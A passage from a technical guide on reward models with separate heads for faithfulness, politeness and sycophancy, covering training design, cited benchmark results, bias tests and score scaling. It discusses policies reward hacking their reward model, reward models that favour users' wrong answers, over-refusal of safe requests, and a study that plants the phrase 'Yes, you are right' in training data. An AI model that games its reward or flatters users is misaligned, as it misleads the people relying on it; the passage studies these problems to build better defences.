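When the backbone is also trained, the exact loss weights don't seem to matter much, so equal weights are a sensible start. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* varied the loss weight on a group of attribute scores from 0.01 to 10, relative to an overall score on the same backbone. Both parts did better than equivalent models trained separately, except that the attribute scores fell slightly behind at 0.01 and the overall score fell slightly behind at 10.

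### How much of the backbone to train

The builder can train the whole backbone, leave it frozen and train larger heads, or add small trainable modules called adapters.

| Design | What training changes | Backbone passes per reply | Can one quality alter another's features? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Backbone and heads | 1 | Yes |
| Frozen backbone, larger heads | Heads | 1 | No |
| One shared adapter | Adapter and heads | 1 | Yes |
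| One adapter per quality | Three adapters and heads | 3 | No |

Full fine-tuning usually gives the most accurate scores when data is plentiful. The same study of joint training tested this with one head on Gemma 2B, a small Google model. With 400,000 training pairs, full fine-tuning ranked 72.1% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 63.8% for a frozen backbone with a trained head. With 40,000 pairs, the figures were 68.8% and 63.9%. On HHH-Alignment, a benchmark from outside the training data, the advantage of full fine-tuning shrank from 7 points with the larger training set to 1.7 with the smaller one. A builder with 16,000 pairs has even less data and may not benefit much.

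A linear head seems to be enough when the backbone is trained too. The study also reproduces results for GRM, a reward model that keeps some text-generation training, with either a linear head or an extra layer of 1,024 units. Across eight comparisons on two backbones, the linear version did better in five, worse in two and the same in one. The backbone can apparently learn features that let a weighted sum separate good replies from bad ones.

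A frozen backbone can't adapt during training, so its heads have to be more capable. *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model for questions that peer reviewers ask about scientific papers. Experts gave 572 question-paper pairs a yes or no on each of three qualities: effort, evidence and grounding. The researchers froze gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and averaged its internal states over the last 50 output tokens. Each quality has its own head, a small transformer (the type of network that language models use) that splits the averaged state into segments, combines information across them and outputs a yes or no. The researchers trained the heads on the equally weighted sum of their classification losses, which took under 30 minutes on one graphics card.

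The transformer heads averaged 72% accuracy with the backbone frozen, compared with 53% for GPT-5 without training on the task. Ordinary multilayer heads reached at most 67%. Training the backbone as well raised the transformer heads' accuracy only to 73%, a difference of fewer than six questions even if all 572 had been in the test set. The larger heads therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost by freezing the backbone. However, the task used yes-or-no labels, and Sharma and colleagues did not test whether these heads also learn well from pairwise comparisons.

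The choice of frozen backbone also matters. Wang, He and colleagues took theirs from an existing reward model and removed its old head, so the backbone had already been trained to distinguish better replies from worse ones. They computed its features once, stored them, and trained the new head on them. This approach is attractive for a first version on a small budget. Its risk is specific to sycophancy, because a reward model that learned to score agreement highly may have discarded details that a sycophancy head needs.

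Adapters fall between the two. The best-known kind, LoRA, leaves a large weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 16 trains about 131,000 weights instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. With one adapter per quality, the sycophancy labels can't alter the politeness features. But the three sets of features are then different, so each reply needs three passes through the backbone, which makes 48 passes per prompt in best-of-16 instead of 16. One adapter shared by all three heads needs only 16, but training one head can then interfere with the others.

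### Comparisons or ratings

Raters could also have scored each reply from 0 to 4, and each head could have learned to predict those ratings by regression, minimising the squared error. Most datasets have only one kind of label, which made it hard to tell which method works better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* collected both kinds of label for the same replies and trained Llama 3.1 70B each way. It tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons in which a reward model should score the better reply higher.

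The model trained by regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, nearly the same as the best purely pairwise model at 92.7. Training the regression model further on comparisons gave 93.7, so the two kinds of label seem to contain partly different information. Turning existing ratings into comparisons worked poorly in the researchers' early trials, so a builder should collect labels in the form that the loss will use.

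Other results are mixed on whether pairwise training works better. In *MASPRM* (2025), a reward model that scores the intermediate steps of a team of language-model agents, the pairwise loss beat squared error on all four datasets, by 0.3 to 9.6 points. Sun and colleagues generally got better results from a simpler classifier than from Bradley–Terry training. The classifier takes one reply at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison.

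With accuracy this close, the labels are a better basis for choosing between comparisons and ratings. Comparisons suit crossed pairs, in which one reply is more courteous and the other more faithful, and ties are easy to include. Ratings have the advantage of a fixed scale. The scores of a regression model mostly stay between 0 and 4, whereas the best pairwise model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave RewardBench replies scores from −33.5 to 2.7. Ratings can also define zero as "no sycophancy", which comparisons alone can't do.

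Comparing replies only within the same prompt also doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. A head could add 5 points to every reply to one prompt and none to the replies to another without changing its loss. Sun and colleagues found that comparisons between replies to different prompts trained better reward models than same-prompt comparisons, especially where the replies to each prompt were very similar. Raters can easily judge which of two replies is more courteous when the prompts differ, so a modest number of such pairs would help make politeness scores comparable across prompts.

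### When one quality has few labels

The faithfulness and sycophancy questions don't apply to every pair, so a builder can easily end up with 40,000 pairs labelled only on politeness and 4,000 labelled only on sycophancy. Batches of 16 drawn at random from all of these would contain about 1.5 sycophancy pairs on average, and roughly 22% of batches would contain none.

When there are ten politeness pairs for every sycophancy pair, drawing equally from both groups corrects the imbalance. But each sycophancy pair then appears ten times as often as each politeness pair, and the model may memorise its wording. A compromise is to draw from each group in proportion to the square root of its number of pairs. Politeness draws then outnumber sycophancy draws by about 3 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, and each sycophancy pair appears about three times as often as each politeness pair.

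Multiplying the loss on rare pairs has the same average effect as repeating them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* used loss weighting for a different purpose, multiplying each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 depending on whether annotators had marked one reply as slightly better, better or much better. The paper describes this as a form of repeated sampling. The RewardBench score rose from 91.5 to 92.7. Another common method, requiring a larger gap between the two replies' scores for stronger preferences, left it at 91.5. For rare labels, repetition is usually steadier because it spreads their influence over many small updates instead of concentrating it in a few large ones.

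The three heads may reach their best accuracy at different times. For example, the sycophancy head may start to memorise its 4,000 pairs while the politeness head is still improving. The builder can save the backbone when the average held-out accuracy is highest, freeze it, and then retrain each head separately, which takes minutes with linear heads and stored features.

### Evidence that heads can help one another

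Apart from cost, the main reason to share a backbone is that labels for one quality may improve the features that the others use. The best evidence comes from *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (ICLR 2026). Its model, SMORM, has an overall head that learns from comparisons and five attribute heads that learn by regression from the HelpSteer2 ratings. The total loss is the sum of the comparison and regression losses, and no reply needs both kinds of label. A developer can use the overall score, the mean of the attribute scores, or the average of the two.

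The researchers tested how well SMORM resists reward hacking when prompts differ from its training data. They trained it on Skywork80K, a public set of 80,000 comparisons, and on HelpSteer2 ratings of replies that appear in both datasets. They then took prompts from a different dataset, Unified-Feedback, and used a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback as the "gold" standard. They used PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train a policy built on Gemma 2B against each reward model, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. For best-of-N, they raised N from 1 to 405.

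| Reward model | Gold score in reinforcement learning | Gold score in best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| GRM, one head plus text-generation training | Rose | Fell as N grew |
| ODIN, separate heads for quality and length | Fell | Rose modestly |
| Overall and attribute models trained separately, then averaged | Rose steadily | Rose, but stayed below the overall model alone |
| SMORM | Rose most | Rose most |

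SMORM's overall score worked about as well on its own as when averaged with the attribute scores. Training on the attribute labels had apparently improved the shared backbone, so the attribute heads were no longer needed for scoring replies. In a separate test on 500 prompts, GPT-4o preferred replies from a policy trained with SMORM over replies from one trained with an ordinary one-head model 71% to 76% of the time. When the base model was the larger Mistral 7B, ordinary reward models showed no clear reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts, though SMORM still did better. SMORM's protection against reward hacking may therefore matter most for small models.

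When the two models are trained separately, a weak attribute model can become a bottleneck, because averaging its scores with a stronger model's can reverse good decisions. Human ratings are expensive, and HelpSteer2 has only about 20,000 rated replies. Mistral 7B, trained on these ratings alone, scored 66.0 on RewardBench. Joint training with 40,000 overall comparisons raised the attribute heads' score to 79.9.

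The study traces some of these errors to noise in attributes that should have been irrelevant. The RM-Bench benchmark includes pairs of replies in the same style, one of which has a factual or logical error. The two replies should get nearly the same complexity score. In the attribute-only model, the difference in complexity scores averaged close to zero, but its variance was 1.29, compared with 0.83 for helpfulness, so random differences in complexity often outweighed real differences in quality. After joint training, the variance fell to 0.11 for complexity and 0.62 for helpfulness. A politeness head could add similar noise when comparing a courteous "no" with a courteous "yes". If it gives them randomly different scores, it interferes with a choice that should depend on faithfulness and sycophancy. Training the head on pairs of equally polite replies reduces this noise directly.

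A 7-billion-parameter SMORM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings scored 88.8. The smaller model was also trained on 40,000 overall comparisons and used an extra network to choose the attribute weights for each prompt, as the earlier reward model ArmoRM did. It was better on chat and slightly worse on safety and reasoning. The two are best treated as equal overall, which is still impressive for a model a tenth of the size.

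### What the theorems assume

The study supports its results with two theorems. The first is that, once training has converged, a reply's average attribute score is at least c times its overall score, minus some slack ε, so a reply with a high overall score can't have a very low average attribute score. The proof assumes that the features are limited in size and vary in every direction, and that the attributes, taken together, correlate positively with overall preference.

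This guarantee is weak for the three scores here. It covers only their average, so a reply that scores 0 for faithfulness, 4 for politeness and 2 for freedom from sycophancy counts the same as one that scores 2 for each. The slack may also be large enough to make the lower limit meaningless. The correlation assumption is doubtful for sycophancy, because people often prefer replies that agree with them. Crossed pairs make the theorem even less applicable, because they are designed to break the correlations it relies on.

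The second, more relevant theorem is that joint training reduces the error of both kinds of head, because every extra label adds information about the shared backbone. The proof sums squared terms, so a label can add information even if two qualities conflict. But the proof also assumes that the backbone has enough capacity to fit all the labels and that training finds such a fit. If either assumption fails, improving one head may damage another.

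A builder could borrow SMORM's method by adding a fourth head for overall preference, training it on a large public dataset, and leaving its score out of the combined score. This would train the backbone on far more data than 16,000 pairs, but the backbone's features could also come to reflect whatever makes users feel agreed with. The extra head is worth trying if the builder checks the sycophancy head on crossed pairs both with and without the extra head.

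### Evidence that objectives can interfere

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied what happens when objectives conflict by training 54 reward models on HH-RLHF. They used six backbones, three random seeds and three kinds of training data: the helpfulness part, the harmlessness part or both. The backbones were GPT-2 and SmolLM2 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, all fully fine-tuned. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs that each model ranked correctly, on the kind of data it was trained on.

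| Backbone | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 69.2 | 70.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1 | 72.1 | 64.7 |
| SmolLM2 135M | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 |

Every mixed model did worse than both of its specialists. In the SmolLM2 family, the shortfall shrank from about 6 points to about 1 as the backbone grew, as one would expect if the problem is limited capacity. GPT-2 large doesn't fit this pattern, though its results also varied a lot between seeds.

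Tanwar and Atanasova also measured retention, which is the share of test items the mixed model got right among those that at least one specialist got right. It averaged 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. These low figures mostly reflect how poorly these small models did on hard benchmarks. If the mixed model's correct answers were unrelated to the specialists', retention would equal the mixed model's accuracy, which was only slightly lower, averaging 50% and 61% on the two groups of tasks.

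The conflict is clearer on single tasks, where the mixed models learned a compromise between refusing and answering. When the right choice was to refuse a dangerous request, the harmlessness models were correct 96% of the time, the helpfulness models almost never, and the mixed models 42% of the time. When a request only sounded dangerous and should have been answered, the harmlessness models were correct 6% of the time, the helpfulness models 91%, and the mixed models 64%.

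To look for a cause, the researchers identified the most active neurons in each specialist. About 50% of the neurons in the two sets combined were in both, compared with 30% for randomly chosen neurons. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off neurons in only one set lowered scores by at most 1.2 points.

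They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model, a technique called activation patching. A task scored +1 if both specialists' activity moved the mixed model's accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50 for shared neurons and +0.38 for random neurons, so the shared neurons seem to carry conflicting information for the two objectives. On helpfulness tasks, the averages barely differed (−0.04 for shared neurons and +0.09 for random ones), so the evidence for conflict comes from the eight harmlessness tasks.

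This applies only partly to a model with three heads, because the mixed models had one. A single score has to rank a refusal either above or below an answer, so it must contradict someone's labels. Separate heads can rank the same two replies in opposite orders, because each combines the shared features in its own way. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that language models represent praise and sycophantic agreement along different directions, which also suggests that there is room for several heads. But the three heads may still conflict inside the backbone, where they all change the same neurons.

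Results from a larger model with separate outputs are more reassuring. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the 70-billion-parameter regression model scored 92.4 on RewardBench when it learned all five attributes and 93.0 when it learned only helpfulness. Part of that 0.6-point difference may come from how the researchers combined the five scores.

No published experiment settles how much faithfulness, politeness and sycophancy interfere with one another. A builder can measure this by training the three-head model and three one-head models on the same backbone with the same labels, then comparing each head with its one-head model on held-out pairs. At an accuracy of 80%, 1,000 pairs give a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so a difference of 1 point is no reason to change the design. If one head falls 5 points behind, the builder can give that quality its own adapter, which adds one more pass per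 reply and leaves the other two heads unchanged.

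## Testing whether each head measures what its name says

A head can predict most of its labels correctly and still measure the wrong quality. For example, a politeness head might score agreement instead of courtesy. To detect this, a builder can check each head's accuracy on new pairs, compare every head's scores with every set of labels, test crossed pairs, change one surface feature at a time, and check the size of the score gaps.

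### Accuracy on held-out pairs

The first measure is the share of held-out pairs, excluding ties, that each head ranks correctly. All pairs from one prompt should be on the same side of the train-test split, or the held-out set will contain near-copies of the training data.

Testing on a random split still misses shortcuts that work in both the training and test data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of a preference dataset, so that each pair was included 20 times and left out five times. One of their two datasets, PRISM, contains replies from 21 language models. There, the strongest predictor of how well the reward models ranked a pair was which language models had written it. On unseen pairs, the reward models also relied too much on simple features such as length and compliance with the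 request. Some test pairs should therefore come from raters and language models absent from the training data.

### Each head against each label

The next step is to test every head against all three sets of labels. Each cell in this invented example gives the percentage of pairs in which the head gave the higher score to the reply that raters picked for that quality. The first number is for 1,000 ordinary pairs and the second is for 400 crossed pairs, all with a clear winner on each quality.

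| Head | Faithfulness labels | Politeness labels | Sycophancy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 86 / 85 | 50 / 55 | 46 / 15 |
| Politeness | 47 / 22 | 88 / 69 | 90 / 78 |
| Sycophancy | 46 / 12 | 79 / 54 | 91 / 88 |

On ordinary pairs, the politeness head's 88% looks healthy. Its 90% on sycophancy labels looks alarming, but some overlap is legitimate, because the more polite reply was also the more sycophantic one in 85% of these pairs. If a head is right with probability p, two sets of labels agree on a share a of the pairs, and the head's errors have nothing to do with the second quality, then it should match the second set of labels at a rate of

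p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

Here the formula gives 0.88 × 0.85 + 0.12 × 0.15, or 77%. The measured 90% is 13 points higher, so the head is responding to agreement itself. The sycophancy head's 79% on politeness labels is what the formula predicts.

In the crossed pairs, the more polite reply is also the more sycophantic one only half the time. On these pairs, the politeness head predicts sycophancy labels better than politeness labels.

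Testing the faithfulness and sycophancy heads separately requires the two extra kinds of pair from the labelling stage. A wrong figure that the user did not suggest should lower only the faithfulness score, and unearned praise should lower only the sycophancy score.

### Where the politeness head fails

The politeness head's results for each kind of pair show what it has learned. These figures continue the invented example, with 200 pairs of each kind.

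| Pair | What a working head does | What this head does |
|---|---|---|
| Courteous correction, blunt correction | Prefers the courteous one | Does so in 90% |
| Courteous agreement, blunt correction | Prefers the agreement | Does so in 97% |
| Courteous correction, blunt agreement | Prefers the correction | Does so in 41% |
| Courteous correction, courteous agreement | Gives nearly equal scores | Prefers the agreement in 93% |

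The first row shows that the politeness head can recognise courtesy, but it rewards agreement slightly more. When the polite reply disagrees with the user, the head does worse than chance (the margin of error is about 7 points). In the combined score, this would undo part of the sycophancy penalty, because the politeness head adds points for the same agreement that the sycophancy head penalises.

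The builder should first give a sample of the failed pairs to new raters. If they also call the blunt agreement more polite, the labelling question is the problem, and the pairs need new labels. If they instead confirm the original labels, the politeness head needs more training pairs like those in the last two rows, including the ties. If the retrained head still fails, the backbone's features probably don't separate courtesy from agreement well enough, and the politeness head needs its own adapter. Lowering the politeness weight would be the wrong repair, because it would also reduce the reward for real courtesy.

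The new training pairs must not come from the test set. A second crossed set, with different prompts and wording, will show whether the head has learned courtesy or only the phrases in the first set.

A builder without constructed pairs can look for natural ones. *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text* (2026) does this for language models that rate texts on several qualities. For each text, it takes the percentile of the human score on the target quality and subtracts the average percentile on the other qualities. At each level of the target score, it then splits the texts into a group with small differences and a group with large ones. If the model's ratings track human scores much less well in the second group, the other qualities are influencing its ratings. Natural pairs have realistic wording, but a dataset may contain few in which a very courteous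 reply firmly disagrees.

### Changing one surface feature at a time

Crossed pairs change a whole reply. A finer test changes one feature and checks whether each score moves as its definition requires:

| Change to the reply | Faithfulness | Politeness | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the length, no new claims | Same | Same | Same |
| One apology added | Same | Same or slightly higher | Same |
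| Two more apologies | Same | Same | Same |
| "You are right" added, user is right | Same | Nearly the same | Same |
| "You are right" added before a correction | Same or lower | Nearly the same | Higher |

The last two rows matter most for the sycophancy head. If the head's score rises in both, it has learned to respond to the phrase whether or not the user deserved it.

Rewriting a reply to add a feature can change other things too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reduced this problem by having a language model rewrite each reply twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so both replies in each pair had been through the same process. For each of five features, they collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs and compared the majority vote with the preferences of four reward models.

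The reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, but on only about 15% of those that tested list formatting. The vagueness result suggests that a reward model may misjudge the vague hedge in the clinical trial example. People preferred the flattering version in about 50% of the pairs that tested sycophancy, and the reward models preferred it about as often. Language models acting as judges preferred it in roughly 75% to 85% of those pairs.

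Those votes measured overall preference, which is the wrong standard for testing a single head. A sycophancy head should give the flattering version a higher sycophancy score even if every voter prefers that version.

Training on pairs like these partly helps. When Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on pairs in which the version with the added feature always lost, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Their performance on RewardBench stayed about the same.

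*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect of length and formatting by presenting each correct and each incorrect answer in three styles: short, long, and long with Markdown formatting. This gives nine comparisons per prompt. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model tested, chose the correct answer 89.0% of the time when it had the more elaborate style, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style. A builder can test the effect of tone on the faithfulness head in the same way, by writing each supported and each unsupported reply in blunt, neutral and courteous versions. The head should be about equally accurate across all nine pairings.

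### Planting "Yes, you are right" in the training data

Surface tests can show that a head relies on a phrase, but not how much bad data it takes to cause this. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured that in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* by adding "Yes, you are right." to the start of replies in HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. They varied the share of pairs that received the phrase and how often it went on the preferred reply. If 40% of pairs contain the phrase and it is on the preferred reply in 70% of those, then 28% of all pairs reward the phrase and 12% penalise it.

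They compared a plain Bradley–Terry model with two methods that limit what the backbone's features can carry. InfoRM compresses the features in general, while their own method, DIR, limits information about the phrase specifically. In DIR, a small classifier predicts which of two replies has the phrase from the difference between their features, and training pushes the backbone towards features that make this prediction difficult. The table gives accuracy on natural pairs, then on adversarial pairs, in which the rejected reply opens with the phrase.

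| Pairs contaminated | Phrase on preferred reply | Bradley–Terry | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 85.2 / 83.1 | 86.0 / 86.6 | 87.5 / 85.1 |
| 40% | 70% | 84.4 / 82.6 | 86.3 / 87.2 | 87.4 / 88.6 |
| 80% | 70% | 86.4 / 79.7 | 86.4 / 84.0 | 87.2 / 86.2 |
| 80% | 30% | 82.3 / 90.7 | 89.5 / 91.9 | 88.0 / 92.2 |

On adversarial pairs, the plain model lost about 2 points at the two lower contamination rates and 6.7 points at the highest, where DIR lost 1 point. DIR was usually the most accurate of the three, but InfoRM did better in some settings, including on adversarial pairs in the first row.

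In the last row, the phrase was usually on the rejected reply, so the plain model learned to penalise it and did 8.4 points better on adversarial pairs than on natural ones. It might also penalise "Yes, you are right" when the user is right, which the experiment didn't test, so the higher score isn't enough to show that the model resists sycophancy. A builder should test the model both when the user is right and when the user is wrong.

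DIR could suit the politeness and faithfulness heads, which should rarely reward an agreement phrase. It would harm the sycophancy head, which needs to detect agreement before it can assess whether the evidence supports that agreement. Because DIR changes the shared backbone, a three-head model would need to confine it to a separate adapter.

### Biases in five existing reward models

Planted phrases are artificial, but similar problems occur in reward models that developers already use. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models that each give a single overall score. Four were recent, including the top model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

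For sycophancy, they took questions where each reward model scored the correct option highest. They then added a suggestion from the user to the prompt and measured how often the model favoured that suggestion.

| Reward model | Favours the user's wrong answer | Favours the user's right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
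| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The ideal figures are 0% and 100%. Even the best model abandoned a correct answer in nearly a quarter of cases because the user had suggested a wrong one. AllenAI-Llama-8B would look nearly perfect if judged only by the right-hand column, so a sycophancy test needs prompts of both kinds.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove each bias without retraining. For each feature they found a direction p, scaled to length 1, by the same averaging method that Vennemeyer and colleagues used for praise and agreement. Before the head computed its score, they removed the part of the state h that lay along p:

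new h = h − (p · h) p

The correction worked well for length and expressions of uncertainty. Before it, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred a correct maths answer to a wrong one 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56.2% of the time when it was verbose. The correction raised the figure for verbose answers to 75.5%. Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" had lowered the five models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and the correction nearly eliminated this drop. It also reduced the effect of the order of a question's options, but only in some models. With all three corrections together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

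Sycophancy was harder to correct. On BigBench questions, the correction cut the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the model was wrong and the user was right, it also accepted the user's answer less often, with the rate falling from 57.0% to 16.8%. On maths questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted wrong suggestions more often than before. The direction captured agreement in general, and agreement is useful evidence when the user is right. Fein and colleagues also class a preference for the writing style of particular language models as resistant to this kind of correction.

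The method may work better on a politeness head, because politeness shouldn't depend on agreement at all, deserved or not. For a linear head with weights v, the correction is the same as replacing v once:

v · (h − (p · h) p) = (v − (v · p) p) · h

The other two heads stay unchanged. The direction should come from courteous corrections paired with equally courteous agreements, or removing it will also take out some real courtesy. Nobody has published a test of this on a politeness head, so the builder should check the edited head on new crossed pairs.

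### Checking the size of the score gaps

The tests so far mostly check which reply scores higher, but the combined score also depends on the size of the gap. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2 means that 88% of raters should prefer the higher-scoring reply. To check this, the builder groups held-out pairs by gap and compares the predicted share in each group with the raters' votes.

Suppose only 73% of votes go to the higher-scoring reply when the gap between the two scores is about 2. That share corresponds to a gap of 1, so the head's scores are twice as far apart as they should be. If other gaps are off by the same factor, dividing the head's scores by 2 corrects them. This doesn't change how the head ranks replies, but it halves the head's influence on the combined score.

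This comparison should use individual votes, because majority votes exaggerate agreement. If 62% of raters prefer a reply, a majority of three random raters will pick it 68% of the time. A head trained on majority votes will therefore learn a score gap of 0.74 instead of 0.5.

Each kind of crossed pair needs its own check. The politeness head in the example usually scores blunt agreements above courteous corrections, and dividing the scores can't fix that order. For tied pairs, where both responses are equally polite, the score gaps should centre on zero. If courteous agreements score 1 point higher on average than courteous corrections, the head has a bias that an overall calibration figure can hide.

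### Named heads as an audit tool

A developer may also want to use the three scores to explain why a reply got the highest overall score. Each head must then be reliable by itself, and a good benchmark result for the combined score is weak evidence that it is. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports a RewardBench score of 89.0 for ArmoRM, which has 19 named heads, but that result measures the weighted combination, which can do well even if some heads are poor.

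The closest published test of individual heads had encouraging results. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained five heads on a frozen backbone to predict the ratings that two language models gave on a scale from 1 to 5. They then used a language model to damage 200 good replies in five ways, each aimed at one quality, and human reviewers corrected the edits.

| Quality damaged | Average fall in the matching score | Replies in which that score fell |
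|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.153 | 88.0% |
| Compliance with instructions | 0.633 | 95.5% |
| Clarity | 0.929 | 100% |
| Coverage | 0.140 | 87.5% |
| Fidelity to context and tone | 0.174 | 100% |

In every case the matching head's score fell most, so the names are informative. But damaging clarity also lowered the compliance score by 0.858, almost as much as it lowered the clarity score. A developer who saw only a low compliance score could easily blame the wrong fault. The small fall in the accuracy score is also a concern. The edits may not have been equally severe, but with equal weights, a typical clarity edit lowered a reply's combined score far more than a typical accuracy edit did.

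Wang, Wu and colleagues also checked whether each head contained information specific to its own quality. They removed the part of each score that the other four scores predicted, did the same for the labels, and correlated what was left. Each head matched its own label best, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.79. Because the labels came from language models, this shows that the heads learned how those models label each quality, which may differ from how people would.

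Results also depend on the test data. Liu and colleagues examined the correctness and verbosity scores of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a much larger model. Correctness scores clearly separated good from bad replies only on safety prompts, where one reply refused a harmful request and the other complied. On maths and code, where errors were subtler, the scores of good and bad replies overlapped heavily. Someone who tested the correctness head only on safety prompts would have missed that it could not reliably detect errors in maths and code.

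Inspecting a head's weights cannot replace these tests. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared internal directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity in ArmoRM. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.341 to 0.954. Nadaf also calculated how much each part of the network contributed to the score, then swapped that part's activity between a good and a bad reply to measure its actual effect. The calculated contributions and measured effects were almost uncorrelated in ArmoRM (−0.027 on average), but this result comes from one pair of replies for each of three qualities.

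Named heads can be used for auditing, but only on the kinds of reply where they have passed testing. A politeness head that passed on factual corrections may fail on advice about a family quarrel, where disagreement takes a different form. The builder should publish each head's accuracy on each kind of test pair alongside its scores, and have people review any kind of reply the tests didn't cover.

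## Putting the scores on one scale and choosing a combining rule

Even if all three heads pass these tests, their total can be misleading because training did not put their scores on a common scale. A Bradley–Terry score has no fixed zero, and its spread depends on how often the raters agreed.

The lack of a fixed zero point can't change which reply to a prompt has the highest weighted sum, because all the candidate replies share the same offset. But it matters when a rule multiplies scores, compares them with a fixed level, or compares replies to different prompts.

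The spread causes trouble even in a plain sum. Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the gap between two scores gives

gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of raters who prefer the higher-scoring reply. If 95% of raters agree on which reply is more polite, the politeness gap is 2.94. If 70% agree on which is more faithful, the faithfulness gap is 0.85. With equal weights, politeness then counts about 3.5 times as much as faithfulness. If those are the gaps between the warm agreement and the blunt correction, the warm agreement wins by about 2.1 points before the sycophancy penalty.

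Raters may agree more about politeness than faithfulness because rudeness is easy to spot, while checking a claim against a source takes work. The replies may also differ more in politeness than in faithfulness, and we can't tell these explanations apart from the labels alone. Sun and colleagues model the chance of a correct label as σ(c × true gap), where c is the raters' consistency and the true gap is the difference between the replies' true scores. In their example with two randomly sampled replies, raters label 67.5% of pairs correctly. Doubling either the raters' consistency or the spread of the true scores raises this to 77.8%.

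Removing the accidental factor of 3.5 and then choosing the weights deliberately is safer than leaving the imbalance alone. A 70 to 30 split is weaker evidence than a 95 to 5 split, which is a reason to give it less weight, but a wrong dose that many raters overlook is no less dangerous than an obvious one. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) reports the same imbalance in image generation. When a preference score and a 0-or-1 faithfulness score were summed raw, the reward with the largest variance dominated and made the weight very hard to tune.

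### Centring, scaling and ranking

| Remedy | Calculation for each head | What it throws away |
|---|---|---|
| Centre per prompt | Subtract the candidates' average score | Whether the candidates are good or bad as a group |
| Divide by a fixed typical gap | Divide by the usual gap between two replies on a reference set | How much more raters agreed on one quality than on another |
| Divide by the prompt's own spread | Divide by the candidates' standard deviation | Whether the candidates differ much at all |
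| Use ranks | Replace each score with its position among the candidates | The size of every gap |

*DARC* (2026) subtracts each scorer's average for the prompt and divides by its standard deviation for that prompt. This needs no reference set, but it can turn noise into a large difference. Suppose four equally courteous replies have politeness scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. After scaling, the first and last are 2.3 points apart, which is enough to outweigh a real difference in faithfulness. Dividing by a fixed typical gap of 2.94 instead leaves them 0.01 apart.

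*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) takes each reward's mean and standard deviation from a reference set and freezes them, so the scale stays fixed as the policy changes. The reference set should resemble the prompts the system will receive, and the builder should measure the scale again after a large change in the policy.

Ranks are unaffected by outliers or by any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order. But they discard the size of the gaps between scores, so a reply that invents a dose may rank only one place below a reply with a slightly loose paraphrase. Adding ranks across heads is also a Borda count, in which each head acts as a voter, so adding a third reply can change which of two others ranks higher. Suppose reply A is more faithful than B, and B is more polite than A, so they tie. If a third reply is the least faithful but falls between them on politeness, A drops a place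 on politeness and B wins.

The exact method may matter less than these examples suggest. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) scores each reply against the rest of its batch with an adjustable sigmoid, which approaches a pure ranking as it gets steeper. Making the sigmoid ten times steeper made little difference to the results on three pairs of objectives, one of which was summary quality and faithfulness. Replacing it with min–max scaling, which maps each reward's lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1, gave similar results on the two pairs tested. For the three heads here, centring per prompt and dividing by a fixed typical gap is a sensible default.

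### The weighted sum

In this invented example, the language model did not produce a courteous correction. Each score measures how far a reply scored above or below a reference reply to the same prompt, after scaling. The last three columns show the results of three combining rules with equal weights.

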